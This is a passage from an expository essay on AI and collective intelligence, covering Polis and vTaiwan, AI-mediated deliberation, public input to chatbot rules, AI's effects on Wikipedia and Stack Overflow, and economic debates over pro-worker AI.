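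Multiplication can also favour a minority too much. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two groups, of 70 and 30 people, and a statement that 60 of the 100 support. If 60 per cent of each group agree, the statement scores 0.36. If all 30 people in the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, it scores 0.43, so Polis ranks it higher even though most of the larger group doesn't support it. Blair and colleagues propose using many divisions instead of one. They would split people by their answers to each of the other statements in turn, check how a statement does on both sides of every split, and average the results. In tests on data from Polis and French presidential elections, this method coped much better with missing votes.

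### What vTaiwan changed

In 2014, students occupied Taiwan's parliament to protest against a trade agreement with China that the government had negotiated in private. Later that year a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v, a group of volunteer programmers, to build a neutral place for public debate. They created vTaiwan, which combined Polis with meetings. According to *Conversation Networks* (2025), the meetings mattered as much as the software, because meetings before the vote produced better statements and later ones turned points of agreement into proposals.

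Its most famous case was about Uber. In 2015 the organisers invited taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers to a Polis conversation. vTaiwan's page for it, *UberX 自用車載客*, stated that the aim was to find views shared across groups, rather than to count how many people held each view. Participants first split into two camps, for and against Uber. Democracy Technologies reports that as people added statements, both camps came to support some of them, including one that the government should set up a fair regulatory regime. Audrey Tang, a co-founder of g0v who later became digital minister, took these points into talks with Uber, the taxi drivers and outside experts.

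It is hard to say how much the vTaiwan consultation contributed to Taiwan's final settlement with Uber. A case study by the European Democracy Hub credits vTaiwan with ending a six-year deadlock by legalising Uber under seven conditions. Polis showed what both camps could accept, but the settlement also took fines, a withdrawal and years of bargaining. Fortune (2016) reported in December that the government was moving to raise Uber's maximum fine from T$150,000 to T$25 million. Uber announced that it would suspend its service the following February, complaining that the government was moving further away from embracing innovation. It later operated through rental-car companies and taxi dispatchers to comply with Taiwan's regulations.

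By 2018 vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, including online sales of alcohol, and its website claimed that 80 per cent of them had led to "decisive government action". Then its influence faded. Jason Hsu, a co-creator of vTaiwan and former legislator, said the government had not used it for any major decision since 2018. In *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?*, Noveck quotes his explanation that legislators didn't take the recommendations seriously because the government did not have to adopt them. Tang adds that vTaiwan relied on volunteers, who met less often during the pandemic.

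Tang also argued that use of the method had grown beyond the platform. By early 2020, according to an interview published by SayIt (2020), civil servants had used a process largely inspired by vTaiwan on 60 cases, and similar methods had spread to the testing of financial technology and self-driving vehicles. This is a fair reply, since a government that copies a method has learned something from it. But adopting the method also moved the process inside the government, where officials have more say over which questions the public gets to discuss.

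One answer to the complaint that results bind nobody is to require the government to respond. Taiwan does this on another platform, Join, where the relevant agency must formally reply with an explanation to any proposal that has 5,000 supporters. By June 2022, 289 of 13,853 proposals, or about 2 per cent, had reached that number. On Madrid's platform, by contrast, only one of 28,000 proposals had become policy. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* finds that the agencies' answers on Join tend to be thorough and genuine, but that people who sign petitions there have little in-depth discussion. Join therefore gives people more power than Taiwan's other platform, but less deliberation.

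The volunteers who now run vTaiwan have started to connect its discussions to Join. They discussed a new anti-fraud law, which they feared gave the state too much power, and then submitted a proposal through Join that passed the threshold. People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* describes a group of five to seven active organisers, without direct government support, whose events attract about 50 people each. Letting 50 volunteers bind the government would be hard to defend, so requiring the government to give reasons may be about as much power as such a process should have.

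### An AI mediator

Polis finds agreement among statements that people have already written, but a language model can also write new ones. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system the team built at Google DeepMind. It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people could reach agreement by exchanging reasons as equals.

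Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The model drafts several statements that the group might endorse. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the one with the best overall ranking. The members then criticise that draft in writing, and the model uses their criticisms to revise it.

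The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those by human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, whereas groups whose members only read one another's opinions were not, which suggests that the mediation itself reduced division. The best statements included minority criticisms as well as the majority's position. The results held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

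The preference for the machine is modest, though the machine is much cheaper and can serve thousands of groups at once. A more serious worry is that the system is designed to win approval, and people may approve of a statement because it is vague. A group can also become less divided but less intelligent by converging on a false belief. Tessler and colleagues measured whether people came together, which is valuable in politics, but a supporter of collective intelligence would also want to know whether the groups' decisions turned out better.

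The participants were also dealing with a machine, not with one another. *Computation and Deliberation*, a post in the Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic life. An earlier experiment, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), came closer to this. It gave one person in a heated political conversation an assistant that suggested how to phrase their messages. They could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Nobody's policy views changed. This is a weaker result than the Habermas Machine's if the aim is to reach a decision, but it is reassuring for anyone who fears that an AI mediator will quietly move people towards its own opinions.

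### Public rules for a chatbot

Public deliberation can also shape AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit co-founded by Divya Siddarth, asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to use Polis to discuss how a chatbot should behave. Participants contributed about 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

Anthropic trains its models partly on a "constitution", a written list of principles. During training, a model compares two answers to a question and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and these choices guide the final model's behaviour. The researchers took the statements with high support across groups, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between answers. For example, a wish for AI to be accessible to disabled people became an instruction to prefer the answer that best accommodates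 them. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on the public's constitution with one trained on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, including age, disability and race, and did equally well at language and mathematics. On contentious subjects, it tended to reframe the question positively where the other model refused to answer. The experiment shows that ordinary people can write usable rules for a model without making it less capable. It doesn't show that public involvement itself reduced the bias, because the two constitutions also differed in wording and emphasis.

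Anthropic had no obligation to use any of these rules. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. A similar OpenAI programme in 2023 funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions. They suggest that better forms of participation may have to come from outside the technology industry. A company keeps most of the power when it pays for a consultation, chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers, even if it listens carefully.

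In one of the largest later exercises, nearly 8,000 people in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis in early 2025 to discuss what the area should be like in 25 years. This was an impressive turnout for a city of about 75,000. Participants cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, and language models from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, summarised the results. But each participant voted on an average of about 130 ideas, or about 3 per cent of the total, and people could get an overview of the discussion only through the software. There was also no comparison group to show whether the city would have made worse plans without it.

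### Wikipedia and the questions people no longer ask in public

Supporters of collective intelligence often point to Wikipedia because it already works on a huge scale. Volunteers write and check its articles under shared rules, including neutrality and a process for reaching consensus. Generative AI has learned a great deal from these articles, but it now gives people less reason to visit the site.

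In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views in recent months were roughly 8 per cent lower than in the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often with material from Wikipedia, and younger people's preference for video. The foundation worries that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers and donors.

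The evidence of harm to contributors is weaker. Reeves, Yin and Simperl, in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, compared 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's launch and found no fall in edits or in the number of editors, but visits grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. Their data end before search engines widely adopted AI summaries, so they can't rule out a later decline.

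Editors also have more bad text to deal with. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, used detection software set to flag only 1 per cent of articles written before ChatGPT. It flagged more than 5 per cent of new English articles from August 2024. A volunteer may need an hour to check the references in a plausible article that a machine can write in seconds. In 2025 English-language editors responded by allowing administrators to delete obviously unreviewed machine-written articles without the usual week of discussion. This is a good example of what supporters mean by collective intelligence, because the group changed its rules to protect the quality of its work.

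Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, declined much faster. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, found that activity fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's launch. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The quality of posts did not change significantly and experienced users withdrew as much as beginners, so the decline was not just a loss of the worst questions.

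The difference between the two sites probably comes from what a visitor contributes. On Stack Overflow, asking a question adds to the site, because the answer stays there for the next person. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead, the public archive immediately misses out on an entry. Most Wikipedia readers never edit, so the site can lose many readers before it loses an editor. In both cases, each person may be better off asking a chatbot while the group slowly loses a resource that everyone uses, including the companies that train chatbots.

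### Better ideas that are more alike

AI can also weaken a group's thinking by making its members' ideas more alike, even when each member's work improves. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Other people, who didn't know how the stories had been written, rated those with AI ideas as better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the stories people had written alone.

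A single writer has no reason to mind if AI makes stories more alike, but a publisher who wants ten different stories does. A town looking for a new idea for its high street has the same problem. Suppose a hundred residents each suggest something, and half of them ask the same chatbot for help. The suggestions may be better written on average, but the town could receive fewer distinct ones, and perhaps miss an unusual one that would have worked.

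The experiment used a single model and very short stories, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in public debate. The effect also depends partly on how the process is designed. Organisers could collect people's ideas before offering them any help, or give different people different models and instructions. They could also use AI mainly to group and compare ideas that people had already written, as in Bowling Green.

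### Who takes part, and who runs the software

The people who join online consultations are rarely typical. Most participants at vTaiwan's recent events are between 20 and 40, well educated and comfortable with technology. Polis gives a small group more weight than an ordinary vote does, but only if its members take part. If the 20 people in the earlier example had stayed at home, statement A would have won with 90 per cent support, and the map would not have shown that anyone was missing.

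Organisers can fix much of this by inviting a representative sample, as they did for Collective Constitutional AI and the virtual citizens' assembly. But sampling costs money and limits how many people can take part, so the tool loses some of the appeal of being open to anyone. Join has attracted older and less technical people without sampling, possibly because it covers subjects such as drunk driving and child abuse, whereas vTaiwan mostly dealt with digital policy. Even a perfect sample wouldn't guarantee that participants think much about the issues. In the conversations Gelauff studied, the median participant's first session lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten came back.

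The people who run the process also influence the result. Across the conversations with enough data, they rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted, although the share was lower in a typical conversation. Organisers could bury unwelcome opinions this way, but the evidence is mildly reassuring. The rejected statements had mostly drawn more passes than other statements, but not significantly more disagreement, so many were probably confusing or off the subject. The Polis software also affects what participants see, because it normally shows popular statements far more often. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supports is 121 times as likely to come up next as an equally divisive one that everyone opposes. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026.

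The best reply to the worry about hidden influence is that anyone can read the code, which is how Gelauff could find the bug. He recommends that organisers publish their rules for accepting statements and reanalyse the votes when a conversation ends. If several reasonable grouping methods select the same statement, the choice of software matters much less. But openness doesn't settle what counts as a good result. *Computing Consensus* (2026) argues that technologists who promise to save democracy with AI are also producing a particular idea of what democracy is. Polis rewards statements that all sides accept, but some political progress has come from demands that most people disliked at first. This limitation matters more if the method spreads. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) propose using a similar ranking for social media feeds.

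Language models are harder to inspect than Polis, because nobody can tell from a model's code why it produced a particular word. At one event, vTaiwan's organisers used AI to remove offensive or emotional language from participants' statements. The AI replaced a Mandarin word that can mean either an ordinary driver or someone who collects cash for fraudsters with "basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused people. The organisers now have participants vote on whether the AI's summaries describe their views correctly. This sensible check gives people authority over the AI, and it is practical for 50 people in a room. With 8,000 people and 4,000 ideas, each participant can say whether the summary is fair to them, but has to trust the software to represent everyone else fairly.

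## Can AI be steered towards raising the value of human work?

People have more say over a technology when somebody needs their cooperation. Workers have power because they can refuse to work, as long as their employer can't easily replace them, while residents who join a public consultation mostly have to hope that officials will listen. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) argues that AI built to match human abilities could take this power away from workers, and that researchers, companies and governments all have reasons to build it anyway.

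### The Turing Trap

The name "Turing Trap" refers to Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, thinks imitating people has been a goal of AI research ever since. People remain necessary when a machine lets them do something new, so they can insist on a share of what they help to produce. Their employer may be able to manage without them if the machine does what they already do.

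Suppose only one technician knows how to restart a factory's machines when they jam. She can ask for higher pay, and managers have to take her seriously if she thinks a new production schedule is unsafe. If the company trains an AI on records of her repairs, it owns knowledge that only she used to have. Brynjolfsson draws here on the economic theory that whoever controls an asset a business can't do without has bargaining power over anything the contract leaves open. Nobody can know everything a business needs, so knowledge in people's heads spreads power among them, but a company can own digitised knowledge, copy it and keep it in one place.

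A fully automated economy could share its income through taxes and benefits. But people who lived on those payments would struggle to stop whoever controlled the machines from cutting the payments, and Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow wealth. He compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners mostly didn't. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they keep an income for decades after employers stop needing them. However, they have votes and a record of past contributions, and people who had never found work would lack that record.

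Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation produces less value. He imagines that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, including herding sheep, making pots and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against machines that only repeat existing tasks, but a weaker one against the automated researcher that OpenAI wants, which is meant to invent new things as well.

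Yet the incentives favour imitation. A professor who asks a student to copy a human ability knows that the task is possible. A manager who replaces one step of a job with a machine can easily measure the saving, and labour is the largest cost in most companies. American tax law adds to these incentives. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

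Brynjolfsson compares two ventures that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. The second yields much less tax because it has no wages subject to payroll or income tax. The comparison exaggerates the problem a little, since the first venture also produces more total income, and the thousand people could work and pay tax elsewhere. But the difference between the tax rates on labour and capital is still a reason to prefer machines even when they are no more productive.

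### Five types of technology

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by widening what workers can do. Expertise here means the know-how for a particular task, and it pays well only if the task is valuable and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in the United States crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while learning to be a controller takes years.

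The paper sorts technologies into five types:

| Type | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at their existing tasks | An electric cable stripper replaces an electrician's hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines get better or cheaper | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Ambiguous |
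| Automating: machines take over workers' tasks | A robot installs the cable | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test | Up for newcomers, possibly down for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| Task-creating: people have new kinds of work to do | Fibre-optic networks need specialists to plan and install them | Up | Yes |

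Only new tasks count as unambiguously pro-worker, because they create demand for expertise that hardly anyone has yet. American statisticians did not recognise data science as an occupation until 2018, for example, but by 2024 it employed 246,000 people at a median wage of $113,000 a year.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the creation of new tasks explains why two centuries of automation have not driven workers' share of national income towards zero. By one estimate, more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that didn't exist in 1940. But new tasks don't necessarily go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs that required more education.

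The scheme also distinguishes saving a worker's time from replacing the work they are paid for. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which automated retyping, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI, which threatened to make it cheap to invent stories, the work they are paid for.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the scheme with three imaginary products for aircraft mechanics, who in the United States need special training and federal certification and earn a median of $79,000.

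The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to tell the wearer exactly what to do. Anyone who can use basic tools and follow directions can service a plane. Airlines then have no reason to keep paying for a mechanic's expertise, so pay falls even if they hire more people.

A trained mechanic uploads photographs, data and notes to the AMT Assistant, which asks questions, suggests tests and fills in the paperwork. It also generates practice repair cases. With its help, mechanics can take on rarer and harder faults, but beginners can also do work that only veterans could do before, so veterans face more competition.

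AMT Liftoff trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Acemoglu and colleagues call only this one of the three unequivocally pro-worker, because they assume that almost nobody does the job yet. They admit that such a technology may be relatively rare. In a few years, when those spacecraft mechanics are experienced, an improved Liftoff could bring them unwelcome competition too.

The Automator would also open a skilled trade to people who now do worse-paid work, which makes the tool harder to judge. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this with ride-hailing apps. American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 per cent of the average wage in 2000 and 55 per cent in 2018, but their numbers rose sharply, which suggests that many people preferred the work to their alternatives.

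### Why companies might choose the wrong tools

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why a profit-seeking company might not buy a tool that makes its workers more productive. Managers in conflict with a union may want machines that make its members easier to replace. Workers who are hard to replace can also command a share of the profits, which gives shareholders a reason to automate even when automation is inefficient. Suppose a company produces £100 million of value a year and pays £40 million of it to its expert staff. A machine that cut the total to £95 million and the pay bill to £20 million would still leave the owners £15 million richer. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

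Developers have reason to keep making automation software because they already know how to build and sell it. Start-ups often hope to sell their products, or themselves, to the same large firms. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame ideology, since many AI researchers regard AGI as the field's highest goal. Workers can also be an obstacle if they don't want to learn a demanding new tool.

The evidence that too little pro-worker AI exists is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues call their reading of it informal and say that no authoritative estimates exist. They also acknowledge that such tools may simply be less profitable or harder to build. In their National Bureau of Economic Research abstract, they write only that market failures "may lead to underinvestment".

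Their real examples don't show that such tools raise wages either. An assistant built by Schneider Electric reportedly halved the time its engineers spend on maintenance reports, but no data on their pay are available. The clearest success is a feature on a Chinese delivery app that turns speech into text and back, so couriers with hearing impairments can phone customers. It closed the gap in customer reviews between them and other couriers.

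Two other examples pose a problem for the whole scheme. Empowerment Companion is an AI assistant that guides custodial workers through their tasks and checks the results. Amazon Flex is an app that hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the first potentially pro-worker, yet they guess that the two hardly differ technologically. They attribute the difference to intention and can't predict whether employers would eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon Flex is used. A buyer who inspected only the software could therefore misjudge whether it is pro-worker.

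### Automating one job can open another

*The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) argues that building machines to match people can be good for most workers. Satnav automated what London taxi drivers had spent three or four years memorising. The drivers' wages fell, but satnav and ride-hailing apps together let almost anyone with a car do similar work. An AI that diagnosed illness could likewise threaten the jobs of America's 760,000 doctors while giving its 3 million nurses more to do.

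An example with invented numbers shows how their model works. A job has an expert half and an ordinary half. A hundred skilled workers each do both and produce £100 of value a day, all of which they receive in pay because they are scarce. Another 300 people can't do the expert half and earn £40 a day elsewhere. Then an AI takes over the expert half. All 400 people can now spend the whole day on the ordinary half, which would double output to £200 each, but dividing the job between person and machine loses 40 per cent of that, leaving £120, or £90 after paying £30 for the AI. If competition for staff makes employers pass all of this on in pay, everyone earns £90. The skilled workers lose £10 a day, the others gain £50, and total daily pay rises from £22,000 to £36,000.

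If there were no other workers to bring in, the AI would be a poor investment, because it would reduce £100 per worker to £90. Employers could still hold down skilled workers' pay by threatening to adopt it, and that is closer to Brynjolfsson's trap.

This good result requires employers to compete. If they could keep everyone's pay at £40, total pay would fall to £16,000 and the owners would take the gains. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that companies which own AI may have enough market power to capture the benefits, so Brynjolfsson's worry about who holds the power remains. The example also assumes that buyers will take almost five times as much output at the old price. If the price and the cost of the AI both halved, each worker would earn £45, hardly more than the 300 had earned before.

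Augmenting tools can increase inequality too. Personal computers came partly out of Engelbart's work on augmenting human intellect, but they raised the earnings of highly educated people most and displaced many clerks and bookkeepers. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want AI developers to automate the skills that earn a few people very high incomes, so that many more people can do the work. In the five-type scheme, this would mostly count as expertise-levelling, which Acemoglu and colleagues call ambiguous.

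Gans responds to that verdict in *wtf is pro worker ai* by pointing out that education is an expertise-levelling technology too. When few people could read, those who could did very well. Schools ended that advantage, but nobody concludes that schools are bad for workers. Gans also finds a tension in the definition, since a tool that widens what workers can do usually makes their expertise less scarce and so less valuable. Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that "ambiguous" doesn't mean undesirable, and they do say that such tools lower prices and help newcomers. But then their label is a poor guide to which tools a government should want.

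### Whether the effect belongs to the technology

In *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, Tadepalli (2026) makes the more fundamental objection that a technology's effect on demand for labour is a property of the economy and can't be inferred from the technology itself. For example, fertiliser automates none of a farmer's tasks, but farms need fewer workers when it raises yields, because people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper.

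The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. Suppose 100 electricians wire 1,000 rooms a month, a new tool raises the number each can wire from 10 to 20, and the price per room halves. If the elasticity is *e*, halving the price multiplies the number of rooms customers want by 2 to the power of *e*. Employment is then the new number of rooms divided by 20.

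| Elasticity of demand | Rooms customers want | Electricians needed | Change in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 200 | doubles |
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | none |
| 0.5 | 1,414 | 71 | falls by about 29% |

If the employer kept the savings instead of lowering the price, customers would still want 1,000 rooms and only 50 electricians would have work. The figures would be the same whether the electricians got a faster cable stripper or a very cheap robot took over half the work in each room. So augmenting and automating tools can each create or destroy jobs.

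The five-type scheme already allows for much of this. It classes labour-augmenting tools as ambiguous because higher output can lower prices. In its example, cable installers' wages fall if prices drop faster than output rises. Tadepalli recognises this but thinks the paper's rhetoric doesn't match it.

Acemoglu and colleagues do have an answer on pay, because the distinction between automation and augmentation helps to predict wages and training. If a robot takes over the expert half of the wiring, there may still be work for 200 people, but the employer no longer has to hire electricians to do it. If electricians get a faster cable stripper instead, their expertise is as necessary as before. Both cases could have the same number of jobs but very different wages and training.

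The scheme has more trouble with technologies that change what people buy. According to an essay by David Oks that Tadepalli cites, cash machines automated part of a bank teller's job but helped tellers' employment by increasing demand for branches. Tellers lost out later, when the iPhone let customers bank without visiting a branch. Yet the iPhone was a task-creating technology, because it created work for app developers. A new task may benefit everyone who does it but harm people in a business that customers then abandon. "Unambiguously pro-worker" is therefore too strong, unless it refers only to the workers who get the new tasks.

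### What has happened at work

The best-known workplace study, *Generative AI at Work* (2023) by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,179 customer-support agents at a software company. The company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies, which the agents could use or ignore. Agents got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Agents with the assistant resolved 14 per cent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents improved by 34 per cent, while the most skilled hardly improved.

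This looks like augmentation because a person still talks to every customer, but Agrawal and colleagues count it as automation because the AI works out the answer, which the best agents could already do. In the five-type scheme, it levels expertise. The study can therefore support a case for either collaboration or automating scarce skills.

The productivity figures also don't measure the effect on jobs. If customers had the same number of problems as before, about 12 per cent fewer agents could handle them by working 14 per cent faster. The best agents had a further reason to feel unfairly treated, since the AI had learned largely from conversations like theirs and helped their less skilled colleagues catch up.

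*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for many American employers. After allowing for changes that affected a whole firm, it found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The researchers' August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts young people's employment in the most exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers.

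Remote work, rather than AI, may explain the pattern. People can do many of the exposed jobs from home, where beginners have a harder time learning from colleagues, so employers may have lost interest in hiring them. The 2025 study tested for this and found that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. Remote work is therefore less likely to be the only cause, but the data are observational and employers seldom record why they didn't hire someone.

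The 2025 study also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks. In occupations where they used it more to augment their work, young people's employment had not fallen in the same way. This is some of the best evidence that the distinction between automation and augmentation matters. But the study classified occupations partly by how people used one general-purpose model, Claude, so the finding is more about how people use AI than about what type of AI they use.

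Those usage data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which uses Anthropic's own AI to classify samples of conversations with Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over the task, and as augmentation if the user works through it with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. In the first report, in February 2025, 57 per cent of conversations were augmentation and 43 per cent automation. By September 2025 automation led by 49 per cent to 47, but in data from November 2025 augmentation led again, by 52 per cent to 45. These figures show no steady shift towards replacing people.

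Businesses that connect Claude directly to their own software use it differently, and the September 2025 report classed 77 per cent of that use as automation. This is partly because such connections suit tasks that run without anyone typing, but it also fits Brynjolfsson's expectation that companies will find automation easier to buy. The index covers only one company's customers, and it classifies conversations rather than jobs, so an architect who hands Claude a planning form to spend the afternoon designing is counted as an example of automation.

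### Nine policies, and what anyone has tried

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions for the United States. Most have a precedent somewhere, but few of these precedents provide a test of AI's effect on work.

| Policy | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|
| Use public money in health care and education to favour tools that support staff | From 2009, federal payments and penalties pushed American hospitals to adopt electronic records |
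| Build AI expertise in government | Britain's AI Security Institute employs specialists, mainly to test models for safety |
| Fund research on pro-worker AI | The US National Science Foundation has had a grant programme on people working with new technology |
| Offer prizes to competing teams | The US defence research agency DARPA has run contests, including one for driverless vehicles |
| Tax labour and machines more equally | The United States equalised its top tax rates on income from labour and capital in 1986, and later undid this |
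| Enforce competition law against dominant AI firms | Authorities already review mergers, though seldom for their effect on the kind of AI that companies build |
| Give workers a voice | Hollywood writers won limits on AI in their 2023 contract, and German works councils have a say over technology that monitors staff |
| Stop companies taking workers' expertise without payment | EU law lets copyright holders opt out of commercial data mining, which does little for know-how that an employer records |
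| Loosen occupational licensing | Many American states let nurse practitioners diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's supervision |

The policy on health care and education has the strongest precedent. About 10 per cent of American hospitals had electronic records before the 2009 law, and nearly all had them within a decade. Government insurance also pays for 43 per cent of the country's health care, so officials could use public spending this way again, for example by paying for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI support. But the records law shows only that public money can spread a technology quickly, not that the technology will help workers. Many doctors complain that electronic records gave them more clerical work.

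DARPA's contest is also a warning that the choice of goal matters more than the method of funding. Prizes can speed up a technology, but this contest helped produce cars that don't need drivers.

Tadepalli divides the nine policies into those that try to change the technology and those that change the incentives to automate. He thinks public purchasing, grants and prizes will fail because nobody can certify a tool as pro-worker in advance. His example is More Like This, a search tool that helps American patent examiners find earlier inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker if examiners use the time they save to compare inventions more deeply, but not if they only do the same work faster.

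A funder could avoid part of this problem by paying for trials instead of labels. A trial could measure whether examiners catch more weak applications, take on harder ones, and still perform well when the tool is switched off. But it could not show how examiners' pay would change if every patent office bought the tool, because that depends on demand.

Tadepalli finds the policies on tax, competition, workers' voice, intellectual property and licensing more coherent, but regards them as redistribution under another name. Gans complains that many of the nine policies have no clear link to a market failure. His criticism is fair for licensing, where looser rules would help newcomers but hurt incumbents, the same trade-off that made expertise-levelling ambiguous. It is less fair for tax, because the tax code favours buying software over hiring people.

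### Whether innovators can be steered

The idea of redirecting innovation comes largely from *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of technology by Acemoglu and Johnson. They argue that whether higher productivity raises wages depends on which technologies powerful people choose to build. Handloom weavers in Britain, for example, lost about two-thirds of their earnings in the early 19th century as factories took over their trade.

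In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith replies that the choice may not exist. As far as he can tell, the book gives no example of a union or government pushing a company towards a different technology to benefit workers, or of an inventor choosing one for that reason. When American unions bargained over new machines in the 1960s, they asked for training to use them. Smith also doubts that automation is needed to explain slow wage growth during the Industrial Revolution. He cites estimates that between 1770 and 1820 real wages grew by about 12 per cent and output per worker by about 16 per cent, so there was little growth to share.

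The delivery app for couriers with hearing impairments is a small answer to Smith, because its developers noticed a problem these workers had and built something to solve it. The example doesn't show that a government could have made them build it.

Smith's stronger argument is that nobody can predict a technology's effects well enough to steer it. Experts expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for them boomed. Economists disagree even about the effects of industrial robots, which factories have used for decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages, while Smith lists studies from Canada, Spain and Japan in which companies that adopted robots employed more people. Both findings can be true, because a company with robots may grow by taking customers from rivals without them, and Acemoglu and Restrepo studied whole local labour markets,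 which include those rivals.

Smith would rather correct the outcome afterwards, with stronger collective bargaining and wage subsidies funded by taxes on income from capital. Officials wouldn't have to decide which inventions are pro-worker to pay a subsidy. Subsidies would also steer technology to some extent, because they reward companies for finding technologies that let them employ more people at higher pay.

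For the clerk on £20 an hour in Siddarth and colleagues' example, a 10 per cent wage subsidy would cut the employer's cost to £18, so a machine costing £19 an hour would no longer be worth using and the clerk would keep the job. One costing £2 an hour would still replace the clerk, but the savings would be large enough to compensate them. The subsidy would be expensive, because it would also go to employers who had no plans to automate. And if AI could do most jobs for £2 an hour, no affordable subsidy would keep people in them, and their incomes would depend on the political promises that Brynjolfsson doesn't trust.

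## Does keeping scientists in charge help or slow discovery?

In most jobs, keeping a person involved mainly costs the employer money, but in science it can also delay a treatment or a better battery. Supporters of human-centred AI therefore have to show that researchers who stay in charge can still make discoveries quickly. Their standard example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that Siddarth and colleagues praised.

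### AlphaFold and the work it leaves

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. The program learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had found and shared in a public archive, so it also depended on decades of collective work. By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had released over 200 million predictions, and in 2024 two of AlphaFold's creators shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

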